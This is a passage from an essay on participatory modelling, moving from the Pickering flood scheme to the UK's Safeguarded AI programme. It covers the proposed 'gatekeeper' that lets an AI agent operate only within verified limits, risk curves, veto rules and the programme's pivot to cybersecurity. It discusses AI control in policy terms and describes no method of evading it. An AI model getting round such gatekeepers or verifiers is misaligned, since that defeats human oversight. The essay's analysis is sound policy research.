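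Changing to the bund model meant that the modellers could no longer study the benefits of helping rain soak into the ground, as they had originally wanted to. The model assumed that the ground was already nearly saturated, which matched the data for 2007. The eventual scheme combined the large bund with 40,000 new trees, restored moorland and over 300 leaky dams. Walker (2015), writing as the partnership's chair in *Slowing the Flow*, says that the land measures alone could not have met the target of cutting the chance of flooding in any one year from 25% to 4%.

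At Christmas 2015, 50 mm of rain fell on the area in 36 hours. Forest Research's *Slowing the flow at Pickering* estimates that the scheme lowered the flood peak by 15–20%, with about half of the reduction due to the land measures, and kept water out of a few homes and the museum. The estimate comes from the partnership itself and covers a single storm. It also doesn't separate the effect of the leaky dams, which resemble the group's idea, from that of the trees and moorland, which are closer to the modellers' original one. In *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*, a 2016 government press release, Walker warns that the measures would not be enough for rainfall like that of 2007.

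It is hard to say how much of the scheme would have happened without the group, since the government was already looking for projects of this kind. *Doing flood risk science differently*, the academics' account of the experiment, describes a further purpose: to create a public able to intervene when everyone else was stuck. The group did well by that standard, because when the Agency's own design became too expensive in 2011, the Agency went back to the residents' idea and tested it, though the idea failed.

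### Group model building

Group model building grew out of system dynamics, a kind of modelling that dates from the 1950s and deals with quantities that build up, drain away and affect one another. If W is the water in a reservoir, I the inflow and R the release, then from one day to the next

W(t + 1) = W(t) + I(t) − R(t)

There is feedback if the operator releases less when W is low. Practitioners involved their clients, often managers, because people seemed more likely to act on a model they had helped make.

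In a typical project, a facilitator helps the group agree on the problem, name the quantities that matter and draw a diagram with arrows showing what affects what. A modeller turns the diagram into equations. The group then compares the resulting simulation with what it knows, asks for corrections and tries out policies. Some groups stop after drawing the diagram and don't build a simulation.

*Group Model Building*, by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, reviews the evidence that participatory modelling works. It excludes projects in which people only operated a finished simulator, because "the client should be able to change the structure of the model". Under that rule, stakeholders who adjust sliders on a finished world model are not taking part in modelling.

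The published review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covered 107 cases. An early version, which covered 81, sorted the outcomes as follows.

| Level | Outcomes recorded |
|---|---|
| Individual | Reaction to the project, insight, commitment, changes in behaviour |
| Group | Communication, consensus, a common language |
| Organisation | Changes made, and the results of those changes |
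| Method | Further use of modelling, and what helped or hindered it |

*Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) reports that 88% of the 107 cases produced positive results. This figure is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Rouwette and colleagues found few reports of negative results and suspected a bias towards success stories. Confidentiality may also prevent consultants from publishing some of their projects. Most reports described one project qualitatively, and the reviewers recorded an outcome only if a report mentioned it, so a project that changed nothing would count as a failure only if its report stated this.

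The list also omits whether participants changed the model's variables and whether the model became more accurate, both of which matter for a world model. It does include consensus, but a group can reach consensus because its model leaves out what its members would have disagreed about, as the reservoir model did when it had no river.

More rigorous studies of a related method were less encouraging. Rouwette and colleagues describe one in which people who used a computer simulation learned about as much about a system as a control group taught in the traditional way. In another, people added some concepts to their picture of the economy, but it remained far simpler than that of experts. Both studies used ready-made simulations, so they may underestimate what people learn by building a model themselves.

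Dwyer and Stave tried to provide a better comparison by following two groups that were advising on urban growth in Las Vegas and sorting each group's comments by subject. A task force of 17 citizens, with professional facilitators, spent less than 5% of its discussion on the causes of the problem and over 40% on solutions. The other group, which used group model building, moved from the problem to its causes and then to solutions. It also scored higher on every measure of process and output, including consensus.

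But there was only one group of each kind. The model-building group consisted of local government staff and met 42 times, while the other group consisted of citizens and met 21 times. Dwyer and Stave also facilitated the model-building group themselves and then assessed both groups. Their protocol was meant to give the same scores whoever applied it, but it couldn't correct for the differences between the groups. The finding about causes is the most believable, since drawing arrows between causes and effects makes people talk about them.

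Other evaluations have similar limits. Akkermans and Vennix (1997) studied six projects and found support for some textbook claims about what makes model building effective, but only partial support or none for others. In *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building* (2015), Scott, Cavana and Cameron were still calling for multi-case studies in applied settings, with more objective measures than surveys. Group model building probably helps people talk about how a problem works, but there is much less evidence that it produces better models.

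### Companion modelling

Companion modelling is mainly for communities that share land or water. Researchers often begin with a role-playing game, in which each farmer might decide what to plant on an imaginary hillside. They use what the players do to write rules for the simulated people in a computer model, show the players the results, and revise the rules when players find them unrealistic. Researchers have used games like this to study land-use change in the mountains of northern Vietnam and soil erosion caused by runoff.

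A game like this would be a good way to extend Dalrymple and colleagues' list of things each person might do, because players do things that modellers haven't thought of. But it can't show that the list is complete, and people may act differently when their own harvest is at stake.

Companion modelling also tends to give participants more influence over how the model represents people than over how it represents physical processes. Landström and colleagues observe that in companion modelling, and in participatory modelling generally, the physical model is usually more settled and most of the invention goes into the social part. The fishing villagers might correct how the model represents fishermen without getting to question how it represents the river.

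### Participation in machine learning

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues brought system dynamics to machine learning in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), which ARIA has cited in a call for proposals. They argue that much unfairness comes from how developers define the problem, before they train a model. They propose that people whom developers usually leave out help map the causes of the problem at that stage.

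Suppose a water company wants software to predict which households will need help in a drought, and plans to train it on past complaints. Residents drawing a diagram of the problem might point out that the people in most difficulty gave up complaining years ago. The company could then look for better data before building the software. The 2020 paper argues for the method but does not test how well it works.

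Participation in AI projects has usually been shallower. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They distinguish between consulting stakeholders, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the design. Most of the participation they found was closer to consultation than to ownership. The Ryedale group would count as collaboration, but it had a year and a research grant, and it didn't have to launch a product.

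### Finding variables and approving a model

The Pickering practice that transfers best is using small groups to find missing variables and local facts. The group doesn't have to be representative, because one villager can tell the modellers that the river matters, just as one resident could have told them what the farmer had done. The size of the finished model also makes little difference, as long as somebody shows people the part that concerns them.

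Local claims still need checking. *In search of 'lost' knowledge and outsourced expertise in flood risk management*, which draws on interviews with consultants, drainage engineers and others after the 2007 floods in East Yorkshire, cautions against treating local knowledge as good and expert knowledge as suspect. In Pickering, residents and modellers corrected each other, which is harder to arrange when a villager sends a suggestion to a software system and gets a reply weeks later.

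Approving a whole model takes more work the larger the model is. In Pickering, the formal meetings alone took each resident about 17 hours, for two fairly simple models of a small area. A world model with a thousand parts of that size would need 8,000 residents and 136,000 hours of their time. At £110,000 a part, it would cost £110m. A large AI programme might find it harder to recruit enough facilitators than to raise the money.

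Later projects may cost less. *Community modelling* (Landström, Becker and colleagues) describes a small group of flooded residents who used free software to model their local problem. A modeller guided them, and social scientists helped them approach the authorities. This approach still needs specialists for every group.

The parts of a model also have to fit together. Suppose a flood on one stream normally reaches a town at noon, and one on a second stream at three. Bunds that delay the first flood by three hours protect the people upstream but make both floods reach the town at once. A group on the first stream could build a perfectly accurate model of its own valley and not notice this. The Ryedale group recognised the danger and recommended that the Agency check the timing of flood peaks before building anything. Its members knew the neighbouring valleys, but people who each work on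 one part of a world model may not know what the neighbouring parts contain.

Artificial intelligence could save modellers some time. The bund model took shape over the two months between meetings, and a language model might now write a first version while the residents are still in the room. But according to the group's report, residents were hesitant to offer their knowledge at first, and came to trust it over time with the help of maps, familiar objects and using the models. A fast system could easily finish the model before they had spoken up. The speed could also discourage objections, which were rare in Holter and colleagues' short sessions.

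Facilitators have a lot of influence that outsiders can't easily see. Bradley's private visits let members say things they might not have said in front of the group, and her reports on these visits shaped the next meeting. A facilitator who worked for the water company could use the same visits to learn of objections in advance and keep them off the agenda. An AI elicitor could do this with thousands of people at once. The Ryedale team recorded its meetings, which would at least let an outsider check what happened in the room.

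Some people with a lot at stake were probably missing from the Ryedale group. Storing water upstream means flooding somebody's land, and one participant predicted that moorland farmers "would go for it straight away" because they earned so little. That may well be true, but it would have been better to ask the farmers. The researchers had also planned to work around Malton, further down the same river system, but moved to Pickering after meeting the people who had replied. Landström and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers represented only themselves. That is fine for a group that proposes ideas, but not for one that sets the weights in a bargain or approves a model on other people's behalf.

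Recruitment would be harder still for a world model. Seventeen of the nineteen people who answered the notices did so after the flood of June 2007, when the danger was obvious. A safety case for a new AI system has to cover harms that haven't happened yet, and few people will give up their evenings to work on those. Choosing participants by lot and paying them would bring in some people who would otherwise stay at home, but they would be less likely to know which farmer altered the river.

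## How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has divided the work

The Ryedale group's research cost less than £110,000. ARIA has £59m for Safeguarded AI, so the programme is a much larger test of who gets to shape a model, and the first one aimed at AI. Its directors had to decide whom to pay to write world models and whom to pay to involve the public, questions the proposals had largely left open.

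### The gatekeeper plan

In his original thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out how another AI agent would affect the world and lets it operate only within agreed limits. He would build it by adapting frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for different jobs. Some would help people write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs that a controller meets the specification. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify.

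Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a kind of sceptic. The scaffolding area would produce languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, to answer people who think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning area would train a verified controller that outperformed existing ones, to answer people who think safety of this kind could never compete economically. The applications area would get an organisation to use such a system in production, to answer people who think nobody would want it.

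He also argued that rival AI developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. His larger aim for the programme was to convince them that the route could meet both conditions.

Dalrymple published the first version in February 2024 and invited public feedback. Some respondents doubted that the tools would suit real industries, so he brought forward the call for applications to let those industries set requirements sooner. He also moved the work on society's role from the machine-learning area to the scaffolding area, where he expected several academic groups to do it in the open. ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning area, so the move probably saved this work.

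### What experts and stakeholders were asked to do

In October 2024, Dalrymple issued a call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration", aimed at economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists. He described two tasks in the scaffolding area that involve people outside the programme. One was to build tools that help domain experts "develop and refine formal world models and specifications". The other was to develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about specifications and acceptable levels of risk. In an appendix summarising the whole programme, he also included decisions about deploying or releasing AI systems in the second task.

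| Task | Domain experts | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the world model | Write and refine it, with AI assistance | No role given |
| Writing the specification | Write and refine it | Deliberate about it |
| Setting acceptable risk | No separate role given | Deliberate about it |
| Deciding on deployment | No separate role given | Take part in collective decisions |

The original thesis says that teams of humans must audit the world model, but does not say whether stakeholders could join them. Under this plan, hydrologists would write the reservoir's model and the villagers would debate how many days the river may run dry. If the hydrologists left the river out of the model, the villagers could not debate that limit.

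The call was broader than the table indicates. Dalrymple welcomed proposals on other topics and suggested that the sociotechnical teams could advise the people building the modelling software. His reading list included Martin and colleagues' proposal that communities help map the causes of a problem before anyone trains a system. A team that wanted villagers to edit the world model could therefore have applied, though none of the open problems listed as examples was directly about this.

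The call offered £3.4m, about 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA was also funding 22 teams to work on the theory behind the modelling languages. It asked them for a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications and proofs. These teams mostly specialise in mathematical fields such as category theory and imprecise probability. One team, led by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex, studies multi-scale abstractions, so its work bears directly on which details a model can safely omit. By August 2026, ARIA listed seven of the 22 projects as closed and the rest as active.

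### Societal risk curves

One of the tasks in the call was to find out what risks a society will accept. Dalrymple suggested using societal risk curves, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation, and adapting them for high-stakes AI. A curve plots F, how often accidents that kill at least N people happen, against N. Regulators can then compare the curve with a limit, which often has the form

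F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much stricter it gets for larger accidents. Suppose C is 0.01 and the water company is comparing two ways of running its dam. Under the first, an accident that kills one person happens once every 100 years on average. Under the second, an accident that kills 100 people happens once every 10,000 years on average. Both average 0.01 deaths a year.

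| Policy | Actual frequency | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death per accident | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 years: passes | 1 in 100 years: passes |
| 100 deaths per accident | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years: passes | 1 in 1,000,000 years: fails |

The choice between a = 1 and a = 2 depends on whether people think one disaster that kills 100 is worse than 100 separate accidents that each kill one, which engineering data can't show. That makes it a good question for public deliberation.

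The curve doesn't record who bears the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, who distinguished the risk to society from the risk to an individual and found that the two often conflict. If the first policy's accidents always kill whoever lives in the cottage just below the dam, that person has a 1% chance of dying each year. Few people would accept this, but the policy stays within both limits.

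*Safety Co-Option* also argues that society has no accepted risk tolerance for AI, which lets developers borrow the language of safety engineering while measuring themselves against speculative thresholds. Asking people to agree on a curve would help, but they would choose only the limit. F would come from the world model, so they would still depend on the modellers for half the comparison. A curve that counts deaths would also miss the harm of a dry river, which kills nobody, so both of the villagers' least favourite policies could have perfect curves. The horizontal axis could show dry days instead, provided somebody suggests it and the model includes the river.

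### The six teams

ARIA chose six teams. Its announcement gives little beyond each project's title and leaders, so the last column of this table is mostly an interpretation of the titles.

| Project | Leaders | What it could let people influence |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | Rules |
| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Possibly the model's structure |
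| Using AI to help govern organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Rules for AI developers |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA Helmholtz Center | Neither model nor preferences: it concerns checking |
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Preferences and thresholds |
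| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Specifications |

Edelman and Lowe's project sounds most relevant to the villagers' complaint, because a better formal model of society might include more of what people care about. But "field building" usually means developing a research community, so researchers would probably write the models.

Rules can also affect a model indirectly. If the law required the company to keep a minimum flow in the river, the verifier couldn't check that an AI system was following the law unless the model included the flow. The villagers might find it easier to get a new law passed, or an old one enforced, than to persuade the modellers.

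The privacy project could help or harm the villagers. A company could use such methods to prove to a regulator that its system meets a specification without revealing trade secrets. But if the world model is also kept secret, the villagers could confirm that the policy is "safe" without learning that the model leaves out the river.

### Deciding which options are acceptable

Brill's team works on social choice, the theory of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Three of its members co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on collective consent. The paper studies how a society could decide which options to permit, leaving the choice between the permitted ones until later. Each person scores every option and says which ones they find acceptable. The procedure may then permit all, some or none of the options.

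The simplest rule permits an option if at least a fixed share of people approve of it. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind evaluate each option independently of the others, treat all voters alike, give the same result for options that everyone scores equally, and never ban an option because an extra person approves of it. But such a rule doesn't distinguish between people who disapprove because they are mildly annoyed and a minority facing disaster.

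They therefore propose a veto for minorities, which adapts earlier work by the economist Hervé Moulin. Let n be the number of voters and S a group of them. The group can block an option c if all its members disapprove of c and

μ(B_S(c)) > 1 − |S|/n

Here μ(B_S(c)) is the share of options that everyone in the group prefers to c. Suppose 100 people are voting on ten ways to run the reservoir, and 25 of them are villagers who all rank the options in the same order. The villagers can block an option if they prefer more than 75% of the list to it, which means their two least favourite. If three of the ten options would dry the river, the villagers can block only two of them.

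The veto covers a fixed share of the listed options, so whoever writes the list can weaken the veto. If the company adds ten slightly different policies that also dry the river, 13 of the 20 options dry the river. The villagers can block only four, so nine remain. An approval threshold might still exclude those nine, but the villagers would need help from other voters.

Dong and colleagues' preferred version gives a minority less power to block options that many other people approve of, which moves the rule towards majority support. They also tested several rules on five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas, and found that rules that lacked a protection in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

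Scoring policies directly has one advantage over stating preferences in the world model's language. A villager who learns from a hydrologist that the third policy dries up the river can reject it even if the model doesn't include the river. However, the procedure doesn't let anyone add a better policy or change the model.

ARIA has also funded related work on lotteries over options. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) concerns asking people questions to find a lottery that everybody accepts. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which followed in November, tries to minimise the total amount by which a lottery violates what people find acceptable. For example, if the villagers will accept at most a 20% chance of policy A and the company insists on at least 50%, no lottery satisfies both. In both papers, people set limits on options that already exist.

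One member of Brill's team has argued for involving people earlier, in a paper that lists Austrian funders and not ARIA. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call for collective decisions throughout the development of machine-learning systems, from whether to use AI at all to the choice of data, objectives and measures. They expect developers to cite technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public. For the choice of architecture, they suggest that developers could shortlist the designs capable of doing the job and let stakeholders choose, or that stakeholders could rule out the designs they find unacceptable.

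Something similar might work for world models. Hydrologists could propose several sets of variables that they know how to model, and the villagers could veto any set that left out the river. Bachmann and colleagues haven't tested their ideas, and they say researchers still need to find ways for people without technical expertise to take part in technical decisions.

### Eighty interviews about medicine supplies

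In ARIA's accounts, the clearest case of outsiders contributing to a model involves SAILS, an applications team led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the uses of Safeguarded AI that seemed most promising. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems that could reduce costs and deliver more medicines on time.

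A warehouse manager knows things about delays that a mathematician wouldn't guess, so interviews like these are an easy way to find missing variables. The answers can affect what the modellers represent, so the interviewees can influence more than the level of acceptable risk. But it's unclear from ARIA's summary whether they saw the finished models or could correct them, as the Pickering residents did.

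The interviewees were also all professionals. They could probably list every step between the factory and the pharmacy, but they might not mention the bus journey that stops a patient collecting her medicine. If the model counts a delivery as successful when it reaches the pharmacy, a planner could save money by supplying fewer pharmacies, and the model would not record the doses she missed. The team could learn about such problems by interviewing ten patients as well.

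### The change of course

In 2025, the machine-learning area was still due to be the programme's largest project. ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18m grant to run the whole research agenda from early 2026 until the end of 2027. The work included training AI systems to turn human knowledge into formal models. To guard against leaks, ARIA wanted the work done in a secure environment, with most inventions kept as trade secrets. This would also have made it harder for outsiders to examine the systems writing the world models.

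In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA would instead make the tools more powerful and extend them to new uses, such as checking software and hardware. It would release them as open source, so AI companies could also use them to train their models.

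The decision left some of the sociotechnical work without its intended user. In the 2024 call, Dalrymple had listed four kinds of useful output, including mathematical theory for training the machine-learning area's verification systems and decision-making rules for the organisation running that area to put into its bylaws. Other AI developers could still adopt such rules, but ARIA can't require them to, whereas it could have made adoption a condition of an £18m grant.

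ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems, but let the existing projects finish. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirmed that the £18m had gone to tooling. She also wrote that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

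| Area in the 2024 plan | What sceptics doubted | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | That anyone could formally specify real-world safety | Expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
| Machine learning | That verified AI could compete economically | Cancelled it |
| Applications | That anyone would use it | Moved the focus to cybersecurity |

By late November 2026, ARIA was supporting eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, more than six times the budget of the sociotechnical call. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Another call is open for teams to build security-critical software and prove its most important properties, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. These projects could produce the prototypes that critics say guaranteed-safe AI lacks, at least for software.

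They will reveal much less about whether the public can influence a world model. In cybersecurity, the model mostly describes a computer program and what an attacker might do to it. Engineers can inspect the program, and the people it protects usually all want to keep attackers out. Suppose the water company installs a verified firewall, the example Dalrymple gave in 2025. The firewall would stop a hacker from shutting the reservoir's gates, but it would let through the company's own order to shut them, which would dry up the river just the same.

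ARIA has good reasons to begin with cybersecurity, where the danger is urgent and results come quickly. But a successful firewall would be little evidence that the same methods would work for a river, where people disagree about what the model should include.

### Assumptions, audits and legitimacy in the 2026 thesis

Ammann's thesis gives stakeholders a somewhat larger role than the 2024 call did. She wants software that helps them express their assumptions as well as their goals, including when their knowledge is tacit or spread across several groups. A fisherman could record that his boat needs half a metre of water, a claim about the world rather than a preference. She leaves open who would decide whether such a claim goes into the model.

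She also wants auditing tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. As AI agents take over more of the proofs, trust in the result will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind it. These tools could be the most useful part of the plan for the villagers. A good one might report that the company's model assumes the water has no effects below the dam, and the villagers could object without having to read the model. However, Ammann describes success as a small human team reliably steering a much larger fleet of AI agents. If everyone on that team works for the company, they may read the same warning and see nothing wrong.

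The thesis also keeps the goal of a common meta-ontology. Ammann compares her most ambitious version of it to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Such a shared language would make it easier to connect the village's model to the company's, but it still wouldn't give the hydrologists a reason to model fish.

The plans for storing models could help when old preferences don't cover a new variable. Ammann wants software that compares two versions of a model by meaning instead of text, and identifies the constraint that a change would violate. If the designers required every stakeholder's preferences to cover every variable, adding the river would violate that constraint, and the software could prompt each person for their preferences about the river.

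Ammann sets a demanding standard for legitimacy. She writes that if the sociotechnical work succeeds, specifications will reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", but she doesn't set the same standard for the world model. People who reflect on a specification may well notice that it leaves out the river, but only if someone lets them look beyond the model. She also asks which institutions could keep these systems accountable and open to challenge after deployment, and a right to challenge could also cover the model.

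### The study of societal impacts

In the 2024 call, ARIA promised a second phase, with another £1m to evaluate Safeguarded AI's effects on society. This phase was to start once the technology was more concrete, and Dalrymple expected to invite proposals around late 2026. In early December 2026, ARIA's funding page listed only the cybersecurity call as open, and its archive of earlier calls included none on societal impacts.

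The call may simply be late, but in May Ammann had already described the tooling area, which includes the sociotechnical work, as fully funded, so it is unclear whether the £1m is still available. The first sociotechnical call allowed about five months between opening and the planned start of work, so if ARIA opened a similar call in January 2027, the researchers would start around June and have only about six months before the programme ends.
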